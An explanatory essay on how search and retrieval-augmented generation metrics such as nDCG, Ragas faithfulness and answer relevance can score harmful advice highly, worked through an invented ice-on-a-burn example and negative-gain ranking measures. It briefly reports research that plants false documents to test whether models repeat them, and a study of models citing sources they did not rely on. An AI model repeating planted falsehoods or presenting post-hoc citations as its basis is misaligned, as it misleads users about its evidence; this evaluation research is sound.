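# Why relevance and faithfulness metrics can rate harmful answers as high quality

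## How search results and AI answers are scored

Search engines return a ranked list of documents, while answer engines write an answer and cite sources. Developers and researchers usually score both on relevance, meaning how well a document or answer addresses the question. They also score written answers on faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. Neither score depends on what happens to someone who follows the advice. A harmful answer, meaning one that would probably hurt the person who acts on it or others, can therefore score as well as a sound one. Most of the evidence on this problem is medical, because medicine is where researchers have labelled harm.

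*Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track* (Clarke, Maistro and Smucker) describes a set of health questions for comparing search engines. One example is "Should I apply ice to a burn?", and the paper classes ice as an unhelpful treatment. The American Burn Association's *Burn First Aid* page also recommends running water, not ice, for minor burns. The American Heart Association's 2024 first-aid guidelines do allow ice on a superficial burn with intact skin if there is no clean running water, but only wrapped in cloth and for at most ten minutes, to prevent frostbite.

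Suppose a web page recommends holding ice directly against a burn. Someone asks an answer engine whether to do this, and it retrieves the page and replies, "Yes. Hold ice directly against the burn to stop the burning and ease the pain," with a link to the page. The reply addresses the question, and both of its claims appear on the cited page, so it scores high on the usual measures of relevance and faithfulness. But a person who follows the advice risks frostbite as well as the burn.

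### Test collections and nDCG

Researchers compare search engines on a test collection, which is a fixed set of questions, documents and human judgments. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) traces this design to the Cranfield paradigm, an early framework for evaluating retrieval systems. The design is attractive because researchers can use the same questions and judgments to score a system built years later.

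The ice question comes from a collection made for TREC, a long-running series of retrieval evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The organisers wrote 50 health questions and used a crawl of more than a billion English web pages from April 2019. Seven research groups submitted 71 "runs", each a set of ranked results for the questions. Nobody can read a billion pages, so organisers of such tests use pooling, in which they merge the top documents from many runs and have human assessors judge only those. Clarke and colleagues report that the organisers cut the pool depth to 20 documents, and the assessors still finished only 35 of the 50 questions.

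TREC (2021) asked those assessors to judge whether each document contained material the user might find useful in answering the question, whether it supported or discouraged the treatment, and how credible it was. The organisers included the last two judgments because they were studying misinformation. For an ordinary test collection, assessors make only some version of the first, which is a judgment of relevance. The TREC assessors graded usefulness from 0 to 2 and were told not to consult the organisers' verdict on the treatment while judging, so a page in favour of ice could earn the full 2.

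A formula then turns the grades into a score for a whole ranking. The standard one is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain, which goes back to Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002). It adds up the grades of the listed documents, counts early ranks more than late ones, and divides by the best total that any ordering could have reached. In a common modern form, with *g* for the grade of the document at rank *i* and *k* for the length of the list:

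$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad \mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}}{\mathrm{DCG\ of\ the\ ideal\ order}}$$

Suppose a search engine returns three pages with grades 1, 2 and 0, in that order. The divisors for the three ranks are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the DCG is 1 + 1.262 + 0 = 2.262. The ideal order swaps the top two pages, which gives a DCG of 2 + 0.631 + 0 = 2.631 and an nDCG of 1. The nDCG of the original order is 2.262 / 2.631, or about 0.86.

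nDCG uses only the grades assessors give to pages and the positions of those pages in the ranking. If the assessors graded only usefulness, nothing else about the pages affects the score. Clarke and colleagues rejected nDCG as their main measure partly because it ignores incorrect information, and scored each run separately against helpful and harmful documents.

Human grades are expensive, so researchers increasingly supplement them with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) combines crowdworkers' grades with a model's grades for 150 queries. It also discusses several known risks of this approach: the same model may both rank the documents and grade the ranking, models may prefer text written by models, and replacing many assessors with one model reduces the variety of opinions.

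Automated relevance judgments also may not match human ones. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that five groups submitted 36 runs of automated relevance judgments, and the best of them reached an agreement of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the human assessors. Better automated judges would agree more closely with the assessors, but they would still not grade harm as long as their task is to reproduce relevance grades.

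### Measures for retrieval-augmented generation

Written answers need other measures, and most of those in use were designed for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a search step picks out passages from a collection or the web in response to the user's question, and a language model uses the question and the passages to write an answer. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) dates the method to work at Meta AI in 2020 and describes it as a remedy for invented facts and out-of-date knowledge.

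Such a system can go wrong in the search, by retrieving irrelevant passages, or in the writing, by adding things that are not in the passages. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) reports that models still frequently produce unsupported or contradictory statements even when the passages are relevant. *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, measures the search with context precision and context recall, and the writing with faithfulness and answer relevance.

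The usual definitions come from *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a toolkit of the same name. All three of its measures rely heavily on an LLM judge, but the judge's task differs for each.

**Context relevance** compares the retrieved passages with the question and doesn't take the answer into account. In the original version, the judge copies out the sentences that could help answer the question, and the score is their share of all retrieved sentences. Four useful sentences out of ten give 0.4. The toolkit no longer counts sentences. According to Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* page, the judge now rates the passages as a whole at 0, 1 or 2 under two differently worded prompts, and the software rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1 and averages them.

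**Faithfulness** compares the answer with the retrieved passages:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims in the answer that the passages support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

To score faithfulness, the judge splits the answer into short statements, then decides, yes or no, whether a reader could infer each one from the passages. In the example on Ragas' *Faithfulness* page, the passage gives Einstein's birth date as 14 March 1879 and calls him German-born. The answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879" splits into a claim about the place, which passes, and a claim about the date, which fails, so the score is 1/2. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) uses a slight variation in which the judge checks each statement against the passages one at a time instead of all together. In every version, only the passages count as evidence, so a medical guideline is considered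 only if the search step fetched it.

**Answer relevance** compares the answer with the question, by a roundabout route. The judge sees the answer and writes questions that it could be answering, three of them by default. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists, then converts the original question and the generated ones. The score is the average cosine similarity between them, a number that reaches 1 when two lists point in the same direction:

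$$\mathrm{Answer\ relevance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(E_{q_i}, E_q)$$

Here *E<sub>q</sub>* is the embedding of the user's question, *E<sub>q<sub>i</sub></sub>* is the embedding of a generated question, and *N* is the number of generated questions. The metric assumes that a good answer lets one reconstruct the question. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* page gives the example of a user who asks where France is and what its capital is. From the answer "France is in western Europe", the judge can only generate questions about location, so the similarity drops. The same page says the score is calculated "without evaluating factual accuracy", a limit that Es and colleagues included in their original definition, so the judge could recover a question about the capital from the wrong answer "Lyon" as well as from "Paris".

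### Why these measures spread

None of the three metrics needs a reference answer, a trusted reply written in advance for comparison. Es and colleagues started from the observation that developers building a RAG system usually have no such answers. Writing them takes experts and time, and users keep asking questions nobody prepared for. NVIDIA's *RAG Evaluation Metrics* lists only the question and the passages as required inputs for context relevance, while context precision and context recall also require a reference. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* recommends faithfulness because it needs no reference answer, so developers can run it on live traffic.

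Convenience also helped Ragas spread. *QuIM-RAG* (2025) notes that it comes integrated with LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building retrieval-augmented systems. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* now includes the faithfulness formula, in an entry that links it to explainability and transparency.

The measures are also reasonably good at detecting made-up claims and answers that stray from the question, as they were designed to do. To test them, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, had ChatGPT write a question on each, and produced pairs of answers or passages of different quality. Two people chose the better one in each pair. The Ragas scores matched their choices in 95% of cases for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. Asking ChatGPT directly for a score from 0 to 10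 gave matches in 72%, 52% and 63% of cases.

How the pairs were built limits what those percentages can support. For faithfulness, ChatGPT wrote one answer with the Wikipedia page and the other without it. For answer relevance, the weaker answer was deliberately incomplete. No pair compared an answer faithful to a good source with one faithful to a bad source, so the test could not show whether the scores distinguish the two, though the faithfulness formula implies they would not.

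### Relevance, faithfulness, correctness and harm

Four properties of an answer are easy to confuse, and the words "quality" and "accuracy" often cover several of them. The clearest way to distinguish them is by what a grader must compare the answer with.

| Property | What the grader compares the answer with | A failure on the burn question |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The question | An account of how doctors classify burns, with nothing about ice |
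| Faithfulness | The retrieved documents | "Cool it for 20 minutes", when no retrieved page gives a duration |
| Correctness | The world, or a trusted reference | "Ice makes burns heal faster", which experiments on pigs did not bear out |
| Harm | What would probably follow if someone acted on it | "Hold ice directly against the skin" |

The 20-minute example is unfaithful but still sound advice, since the American Heart Association suggests cooling for 5 to 20 minutes. Answers that are faithful but incorrect also turn up in ordinary evaluations. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 questions about Cambodian telecom documents, with reference answers by domain experts. The model with the highest faithfulness, 0.859, scored only 0.303 on factual correctness, which measures agreement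 with the experts' answers. The correctness score also falls when an answer omits something the experts included, so 0.303 does not mean that 70% of the model's statements were false. The search step probably explains part of the gap between the two scores, because a model can be faithful to the wrong passage, and the search put the right one among the top three for only 28.5% of the questions.

Incorrect answers also differ in how much harm they can cause. A wrong date for a telecom decree may hurt nobody, but a wrong instruction about a burn can damage skin. Some developers of medical systems already score accuracy and safety separately. For *HandsOnAid* (2026), an offline first-aid assistant, a medical professional reviewed the test questions and their reference answers. The scores in the second round of review were 4.5 out of 5 for relevance and 4.0 for both accuracy and safety.

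Harm also takes two forms. An error of commission is advice to do something one should not do, such as putting ice on bare skin. An error of omission leaves out something the answer needed. For example, a person with a blistered burn across the hand might read, correctly, that they should hold it under cool running water and then cover it with a clean dressing. The American Heart Association also advises anyone with a partial-thickness burn on the hands, face, feet or genitals to see a health care professional promptly, because such burns may need surgery to prevent permanent disability. If the answer omits that advice, every sentence in it can be true and the person may still stay home with an injury that needs treatment.

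## Why a harmful answer can earn a perfect score

Suppose the search step for the earlier question, "Should I put ice on a burn?", retrieves only one page, which wrongly recommends holding ice directly against the skin for 20 minutes to ease the pain. The table gives four possible answers. The page and answers are invented, and the scores were calculated by hand from the formulas.

| | Answer | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | If the person acts on it |
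|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes. Hold ice directly against the burn. Keep it there for 20 minutes. It will ease the pain." | 3/3 = 1 | About 0.9 | Risk of frostbite on top of the burn |
| B | "No. Hold the burn under cool running water. Ice on bare skin can cause frostbite." | 0/3 = 0 | About 0.9 | Sound first aid |
| C | Answer A, then "Ice on bare skin can cause frostbite." | 3/4 = 0.75 | About 0.9, or slightly less | The same risk as A, but with a reason to stop |
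| D | "I can't advise you on treating burns." | 0/0 | 0 | No injury from the advice, but no help |

The ice answer (A) gets full marks for faithfulness because all three of its claims are on the page. The running-water answer (B) is correct but scores zero because the model drew it from its training, and none of it is on the page. The ice answer with a frostbite warning (C) loses a quarter of its score because the warning, the one sentence that might prevent an injury, is not on the page.

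The relevance scores of 0.9 are an assumption. The Ragas documentation shows a score of 0.917 for a one-sentence answer about the date of the first Super Bowl, and direct answers to the burn question would probably score close to that. The score depends on how well a judge can reconstruct the question from the answer. A judge can easily guess "Should I put ice on a burn?" from either a yes or a no, so the ice answer and the running-water answer get about the same relevance score.

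The frostbite warning may also lower this score slightly, because the same documentation lists unnecessary details among the things that reduce it. Suppose two of the judge's three questions are about icing burns and each has a similarity of 0.92 to the original question, while the third, "Can ice cause frostbite?", has a similarity of 0.7. The average is about 0.85 instead of 0.92.

From safest to most dangerous, the answers are running water, the refusal, ice with a warning, and ice alone. The refusal's place is debatable, since a person without advice may do something worse. Faithfulness scores rank the three answers that make claims in the opposite order. If the refusal counts as fully faithful, averaging faithfulness with relevance reverses the whole list. Ice alone then gets 0.95, ice with a warning about 0.8, the refusal 0.5, and running water 0.45.

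### How the metrics score refusals

The refusal contains no factual claims, so the faithfulness formula divides zero by zero and the developer has to pick a value. The sample code from Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, returns 1.0. Its judge prompt also leaves statements like "I don't know" out of the count, so that a model doesn't lose points for honesty.

Answer relevance penalizes refusals much more heavily. The formula in the Ragas documentation has no rule about refusals, but the software does. *All for law and law for all* (2025), a study of question answering over legal documents, reports that the code has a second step, which classifies the answer as committal or noncommittal and multiplies the score by 0 if the answer is evasive, vague or ambiguous. AutoRAG-Research, another toolkit, reproduces the Ragas logic and sets the score to 0 if the judge flags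 the answer as noncommittal every time it writes a question.

This rule can largely determine the score. When the legal researchers rescored the answers for one set of contracts without the multiplier, their baseline and hand-tuned prompts both scored around 0.9. They concluded that the standard score mainly reflects how often a system gives noncommittal answers.

There is a reasonable case for giving refusals a relevance score of zero. Langfuse's *Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications* recommends marking them as not relevant "even when refusing was the right behavior". If refusals counted as relevant, a system could grow more cautious without its score falling. Langfuse's solution is to record refusals as a separate score, so that a developer can see the refusal rate rise. But the rate alone doesn't distinguish a refusal that prevented an injury from one that withheld first aid.

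The penalty also appears in experiments. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) tested systems that answer scientific questions from ten supplied documents, some of them irrelevant. One pipeline discarded weak passages before writing, removed unsupported citations afterwards, and abstained when the remaining passages lacked an answer. It had the highest faithfulness of the four systems scored with Ragas (0.784) and the lowest answer relevance (0.476). GPT-5.5 Thinking, which received all ten documents in full, had the highest relevance (0.756) but a faithfulness of only 0.559.

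Michaels and Johnson attribute the low faithfulness to the model answering mostly from its training. Its answers are therefore similar in kind to the running-water answer. They were closer than any other system's to the organisers' hidden reference answers in wording and meaning, so they may often have been right, although resemblance to a reference is only a rough guide to correctness. The test had only 47 questions and one uncalibrated judge, and the cautious pipeline's gain in citation faithfulness over a simpler baseline was not statistically significant.

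Other evaluations treat refusals differently. *RAGtifier* (2025), an entry in a competition for retrieval-augmented systems, uses a judge prompt that grades correctness from -1 for an incorrect answer to 2 for a correct one without irrelevant material, and gives an abstention 0. If the judge had a trusted reference answer that recommended running water, the refusal would score higher than the ice answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) has the judge classify refusals first and gives a quality score only to attempted answers. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) counts a refusal as a success only when the answer is missing from the retrieved text. A refusal to the burn question would earn no credit because the page contains an answer, though a dangerous one.

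### How the metrics score added warnings

If the sources support *n* of an answer's claims and lack the other *w*, its faithfulness is *n*/(*n* + *w*), even if all the claims are true. A correct warning that is missing from the sources therefore lowers the score exactly as much as an invented fact would.

Faithfulness scores could affect which changes developers release. Langfuse suggests an automatic test that rejects a software change if average faithfulness falls. Suppose every answer makes three claims, all supported, and a developer rewrites the model's instructions so that each answer also includes one correct safety warning from the model's own knowledge. Average faithfulness would drop from 1 to 0.75, and the test would reject the safer version.

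In practice, LLM judges may be more lenient than the formula. Langfuse warns that they tend to mark true statements as supported even when the passages don't contain them, and advises developers to forbid this in the prompt. That instruction would stop a judge from accepting the frostbite warning, which it might otherwise do.

The toolkit DeepEval uses a looser definition of faithfulness, under which a claim passes if it does not contradict the retrieved text. The frostbite warning doesn't strictly contradict a page about using ice for pain, so the ice answer with the warning could get 4/4. The running-water answer would probably get 2/3, since only its "no" conflicts with the page. These scores are uncertain because an FAQ in DeepEval's documentation gives the stricter rule, under which a true claim absent from the text still counts as unfaithful.

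The looser rule can also give a high score to answers that aren't based on any documents. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval on a model that had received no documents. The model's faithfulness score was 0.978, higher than the 0.893 to 0.902 of the systems that had documents, because there was nothing for its claims to contradict. The paper treats the score as a measurement artifact and recommends reading faithfulness alongside answer relevance. Answer relevance would expose an answer that strays from the question, but not dangerous advice that answers it directly.

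### Six routes to a high score

The ice answer scores well because it repeats a false source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that an answer with proper citations can still be wrong if the cited document contains false information. Researchers have planted such documents to test how readily models repeat them. But harmful answers can also score well when every source is accurate.

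**Correct advice can be wrong for the person asking.** The American Heart Association allows ice wrapped in cloth only for superficial burns with intact skin. Suppose someone writes that their burn has blistered and the skin has come off, and the answer engine replies from a page about superficial burns: "You can use ice wrapped in a cloth for up to ten minutes." A judge that compares this sentence with the page will probably find support for it. In Langfuse's sample prompt, the judge receives the retrieved text and the answer but not the question, so it cannot take the broken skin into account.

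**A needed warning is missing.** Faithfulness is calculated only from the claims an answer makes, so omitting a needed one doesn't lower the score. In the case of the blistered hand, suppose the retrieved page gives three first-aid instructions and advises seeing a health care professional. An answer with all four points gets 4/4, and an answer that leaves out the advice to see a professional gets 3/3. Answer relevance can detect when an answer skips part of the question, but when to see a doctor isn't part of a question that asks only about ice.

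It is not obvious how to write the missing term. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, tried to do so for one narrow kind of omission. In their example, an answer recommends a product on the strength of a review and fails to mention that a paid affiliate wrote it. The citation supports the recommendation, but the reader is missing something important. Their rule uses four yes-or-no judgments:

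$$R = I \times A \times M \times (1 - D)$$

*I* is 1 if the source has a relevant relationship with the product, *A* is 1 if the answer adopts the source's claim, *M* is 1 if the relationship affects how a reader should interpret the claim, and *D* is 1 if the answer discloses the relationship. The result is 1, meaning an omission, only when *I*, *A* and *M* are 1 and *D* is 0. If any of the four is unknown, the case is unresolved.

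Zhou and colleagues have tested the rule only on synthetic records with the judgments already filled in. Those tests confirm that the software follows the rule, but not that graders can apply it to real web pages. *M* is the difficult part because somebody has to decide what the reader needed to know. A version for medical advice would have the same difficulty, and the grader may need information that is in neither the answer nor the retrieved page.

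**The question has a dangerous premise.** If someone asks "How long should I hold ice directly on a burn?", the reply "20 minutes" addresses the question perfectly. A better reply would be "Don't put ice on bare skin; use cool running water." A judge might generate the question "How should I treat a burn?" from that reply, and this is less similar to the original. Langfuse's judge prompt, which produces a direct yes-or-no verdict, has a rule that answering "a related but different question is not relevant". A judge could easily apply that rule to the better reply.

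**The request seeks harm.** Suppose someone burns another person and asks how to hide the injury from a doctor. If the retrieved pages contain usable methods, an answer that repeats them is relevant and faithful. It may also be correct, which makes it more harmful. A refusal gets a relevance of 0, so a system that helps the abuser scores higher on relevance.

**A grave error may barely change a system's average score, even when the metric detects it.** If 999 answers out of 1,000 have a faithfulness of 1 and the other contains an invented, dangerous instruction and gets 0, the average is 0.999. A system that adds one harmless unsupported detail to every tenth answer, losing 0.25 each time, averages 0.975 and looks worse. Scores that weight errors by severity are meant to prevent this. Sampling adds to the problem on live traffic. Langfuse advises developers that judging 5 to 10 percent of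 it is typically enough to see a trend, but at that rate a single dangerous answer has at least a 90% chance of not being judged at all.

### Citations the model did not rely on

Researchers also use "faithfulness" in a different sense. Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, which is close to what Ragas calls faithfulness. They call it *faithful* only if the model also relied on that document to produce the statement, a condition more clearly called "reliance".

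A cited document can support a sentence even if the model did not use the document to write it. For example, a model may have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write that, and then cite whichever retrieved document agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The sentence and the citation look the same as they would if the model had taken the fact from the document.

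To look for it, they tested Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each, and collected its cited answers. They then took a short phrase from a statement in an answer, added it to a passage that didn't support that statement, and ran the question again. For the question of who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they inserted "Carl Weathers" into a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model answered correctly and cited the Nixon passage as one of its sources.

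When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% (273 of 476) if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The paper's headline figure of "up to 57%" is the highest result from three conditions in a test of one model with altered documents, so it does not estimate how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

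A follow-up test supports the interpretation, though the results are noisy. Given only the altered document, the model reproduced the statement in 14 to 21% of cases, so most of these documents probably didn't contain enough to answer from. But given all the documents it had originally cited, the model still reproduced it in only 30 to 43% of cases, which suggests that its output is also unstable.

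Advice isn't necessarily safe because a model relied on the source it cites. If the ice page supports the answer and the model took its advice from that page, the person still risks frostbite. Reliance does affect whether correcting the source will correct the answer. A model that would have recommended ice anyway may keep doing so after someone fixes the page. The ordinary faithfulness score would then become useful, because the corrected page would no longer support the answer.

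### The case for leaving faithfulness alone

Defenders of faithfulness can reply that it was never meant to measure truth or safety, which other metrics should cover. LatticeFlow AI's *RAG Faithfulness* describes it as measuring only the relationship between the response and the retrieved references, unlike metrics that also check facts. On this view, the ice answer's 3/3 is accurate because the model correctly reported a source that was wrong, and the developer should correct or remove that source.

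A narrow measure also makes faults easier to find. Langfuse argues against combining relevance, faithfulness and factual accuracy into one "quality" score, because a combined score doesn't show which one failed. A faithful but irrelevant answer may mean that the search step fetched the wrong documents, while a relevant but unfaithful answer may mean that the model didn't use the good documents it was given. A measure that also fell whenever a source was false would no longer distinguish these faults.

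Defenders could also argue that keeping to the sources is safer. The running-water answer happens to be right, but a model that sets its sources aside may invent a dose next time, and the user will have no document to check it against. The metric also couldn't simply give credit for true claims that the sources lack. Someone would first have to establish which claims are true, and faithfulness is attractive because it works without a trusted answer.

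People sometimes read more into the faithfulness score than its formula measures. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of question answering about AI policy, uses faithfulness as its one key metric for the answer-writing model and describes it as a test of the model's ability "not to hallucinate and be truthful". DeepEval's formula labels the claims that pass "truthful claims". *All for law and law for all* chose its preferred model and prompt based on faithfulness and a text-similarity score. It describes both as comparisons between the answers and the retrieved text, so neither would reveal that a retrieved text was wrong.

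Fixing the sources also addresses fewer of the routes than it might seem to. The table compares it with the other remedy that defenders recommend, a separate check against a trusted answer.

| Route to a high score | Would accurate sources prevent it? | Would a trusted answer expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| False source | Yes | Yes |
| Right advice, wrong person | No | Only if an expert wrote it for that person's situation |
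| Missing warning | Not if the model leaves the warning out | Yes, if it includes the warning |
| Dangerous premise | Sometimes, if a page corrects the premise and the model repeats the correction | Yes, if it rejects the premise |
| Harmful request | No | Only if the trusted answer is a refusal |
| Error lost in an average | No | It exposes the error, but another average can hide it again |

Accurate sources fully solve only the problem in the first row, and only where somebody can ensure that the sources are accurate. Langfuse recommends faithfulness partly because it checks answers against "documents you control". A company controls its refund policy and a hospital controls its own guidelines, but the operator of an answer engine that searches the open web can exclude some bad sites and cannot correct the pages.

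Checking a response against a trusted answer covers more, but it can still miss a harmful addition. The competition that *RAGtifier* entered scored responses for correctness and faithfulness. According to the *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), the correctness score combined how much of the reference answer's vital information a response covered with the share of the response's own vital claims that related to the question. Suppose the reference answer is to cool the burn under running water and cover it with a clean dressing, and a response gives both instructions and then adds "hold ice against it overnight". The response covers the whole reference and the extra instruction is on topic, so by those definitions the correctness score doesn't fall. Faithfulness would catch the addition only if the retrieved passages didn't recommend it. To limit costs, the competition also had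 the judge read only the first 300 words of each response, so a dangerous instruction after that point would not affect either score.

Comparing a response with a trusted answer also requires having one, and Langfuse notes that live users' questions never come with one. Unless a developer adds another check for harm, advice given to real people can be scored only on relevance and faithfulness.

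## Ranking measures that subtract for harmful documents

nDCG normally gives points for useful documents and takes none away, so the most a dangerous page can cost a search engine is a wasted place in the list. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search, have proposed ways to charge for bad results since the 1970s. Most of these charge for pages that are off topic, unreliable or spam, and few charge for pages that could injure someone.

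### Utility and the cost of errors

Cooper (1973), in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, argued that the near-ideal measure would be the value users put on a system's output. *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness part II* expresses this value as the number of "utiles (e.g. dollars)" people would have given up to use the system. On that scale, a result that injured someone could have a negative value. Cooper thought that asking users directly was impractical, and proposed choosing a substitute measure either by experiment or by how reasonable its simplifying assumptions are.

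Users can also misjudge how much a result helped them. Someone who reads that ice is good for burns and feels the pain ease may value the page highly until they notice frostbite. Soergel, in *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, replied to Cooper that utility should mean how much the user's performance on a task improves, and that satisfaction is a poor substitute. If the task is to limit the injury, the ice page fails even if the reader was pleased with it. But to score a system this way, researchers have to find out what happened after the search, which takes far more work than grading pages.

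The probability ranking principle holds that a search engine should list documents in order of their probability of being relevant or useful. *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) showed that the principle is justified only under certain assumptions. Its main problem, according to the paper, is that it considers each document independently of the rest. That could matter for harmful pages too, since a page recommending ice may do less damage to someone who has just read why ice is dangerous.

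*Probabilistic Retrieval*, a chapter of van Rijsbergen's textbook, derives the principle from a decision rule that assigns a loss to each type of error. It calls the usual assumption, that every error costs the same, "not so reasonable". A later textbook section, *The PRP with retrieval costs* (2008), uses two costs: *C*<sub>0</sub> for retrieving a document that isn't relevant and *C*<sub>1</sub> for missing one that is. The next document in the list should be the one with the lowest value of

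$$C_0 \cdot P(\text{not relevant}) - C_1 \cdot P(\text{relevant})$$

Suppose one page is 90% likely to be relevant and another 60%. With *C*<sub>0</sub> = 1 and *C*<sub>1</sub> = 2, their values are -1.7 and -0.8, and the first page ranks higher because its value is lower. If *C*<sub>0</sub> rises to 10, the values become -0.8 and 2.8, and the order stays the same. No positive costs can reverse it, because they are the same for every page and the expression falls as the probability of relevance rises. The costs only affect where the list should stop. They could move a dangerous page down only if they depended on what the page recommends.

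TREC's filtering tracks turned fixed costs into official scores. In filtering, documents arrive in a stream and the system decides which to pass on to a user with a standing interest. According to NIST's *Overview* of the 1995 track, the organisers judged unranked sets of documents by three utility functions, which favoured precision, recall or a balance of the two. A slide on the later TREC-9 track, NIST's *Filtering Track*, gives this utility:

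$$\mathrm{T9U} = 2R_+ - N_+$$

Here *R*<sub>+</sub> is the number of relevant documents the system delivered and *N*<sub>+</sub> is the number of irrelevant ones. Ten relevant and eight irrelevant documents give a score of 12. Delivering a document with probability *p* of being relevant adds 2*p* and subtracts 1 - *p* on average, so it raises the expected score whenever *p* is above one third.

The score also had a lower bound, which kept one very bad topic result from dominating a system's average. But once a system reached the bound on a topic, further mistakes did not lower its score. Although TREC-9 used a medical collection, the score subtracted points only for irrelevance, so an article recommending a dangerous treatment for the right disease could earn two points.

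A recent approach attaches costs to the decision that someone makes after reading. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, consider patent examiners and medical reviewers who read through search results before making a yes-or-no choice. In the medical case, the choice is whether to adopt a diagnostic test. There are four payoffs: a benefit *B* for adopting a good test, a gain *G* for rejecting a bad one, a loss *L<sub>r</sub>* for adopting a bad one and a loss *L<sub>g</sub>* for rejecting a good one. The reviewer should adopt the test only if the probability that it is good exceeds

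$$q^* = \frac{G + L_r}{B + L_g + G + L_r}$$

If all four amounts are 1, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss from adopting a bad test is 9 instead, the threshold rises to 10/12, or about 0.83.

The payoffs also determine how much to read, and the reviewer reads more when the stakes are higher. At a probability of 0.7, knowing the truth for certain would be worth 0.6 with equal payoffs and 1.4 with the larger loss. Under the rule, the reviewer multiplies this value by the chance that the next document bears on the decision, and continues only if the result outweighs the effort of reading it.

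In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, these rules generally produced higher net utility than rules that stop after finding a target share of the relevant documents. That result holds for the costs and payoffs that Fletcher and Stevenson chose. Their method tells a reviewer when to stop but does not change the order of the list.

### Negative gains in nDCG

A simple way to make nDCG penalize bad pages is to give them grades below zero. With ordinary relevance grades, a page about burns that is rated very useful but is wrong (page H) might have a gain of 2, and one that is useful and right (page C) a gain of 1. As in the earlier example, the order H, C then has an nDCG of 1 and the order C, H has 0.86, so the list with the wrong page first scores higher.

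If H's gain is -2 instead, the totals are -1.37 for the list H, C and -0.26 for the list C, H, so the list with the correct page first has the higher total. But nDCG then divides each total by the highest possible total, which is -0.26. Dividing by a negative number reverses the order again, so the better list gets 1 and the worse list gets -1.37 / -0.26, or about 5.2.

The scores also become erratic when the best total is close to zero. If H's gain is -1.5, the best total is 0.054 and the order H, C scores about -16. One such question could outweigh dozens of ordinary ones in an average.

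*The Impact of Negative Relevance Judgments on NDCG* (Gienapp et al., 2020) suggests that this is probably why widely used software changes negative grades to zero. The change keeps scores between 0 and 1 but treats a spam page the same as a page nobody judged. In TREC's 2010 to 2014 web tracks, between about 2% and 6% of the judged documents had a label of -2, according to *IR Evaluation and Learning in the Presence of Forbidden Documents* (Carmel et al., 2022). The official score counted these as zero, so participants had no incentive to remove them.

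Gienapp and colleagues proposed keeping the negative grades and changing the normalisation. If *W* is the total of the worst possible order and *I* the total of the best, the score is

$$\mathrm{nDCG_{min}} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG} - W}{I - W}$$

For the two pages, the order H, C now scores 0 and C, H scores 1. Their paper reports that this makes nDCG more stable and reliable than setting negative grades to zero, without losing statistical power.

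This works as long as the search engine has to return every page. Carmel and colleagues point out that it fails if the engine can leave pages out, as one would want with a harmful page. Returning only C gives a total of 1, which is better than the supposed best of -0.26, and a score of 2.14. Carmel and colleagues' measure, nDCG<sub>f</sub>, uses the same formula but takes the best and worst totals over all possible selections and orders of pages. The best selection here is C alone, with a total of 1, and the worst is H alone, with -2. The table applies each measure to the two pages.

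| Results shown | nDCG, H = 2 | Raw total, H = -2 | nDCG, H = -2 | nDCG<sub>min</sub>, H = -2 | nDCG<sub>f</sub>, H = -2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 0.38 | 1 | -3.82 | 2.14 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| C, then H | 0.86 | -0.26 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| H, then C | 1 | -1.37 | 5.23 | 0 | 0.21 |
| H only | 0.76 | -2 | 7.64 | -0.57 | 0 |

nDCG<sub>f</sub> gives the same order as the raw totals and stays between 0 and 1. It also gives a higher score to an empty page than to a list with the right answer first and the wrong one second. That depends entirely on the penalty. With H at -1, the two-page list would score 0.68 and the empty one 0.5. With H at -10, the figures would be 0.43 and 0.91. Whoever sets the penalty therefore decides how much help a search engine should withhold to avoid showing something bad.

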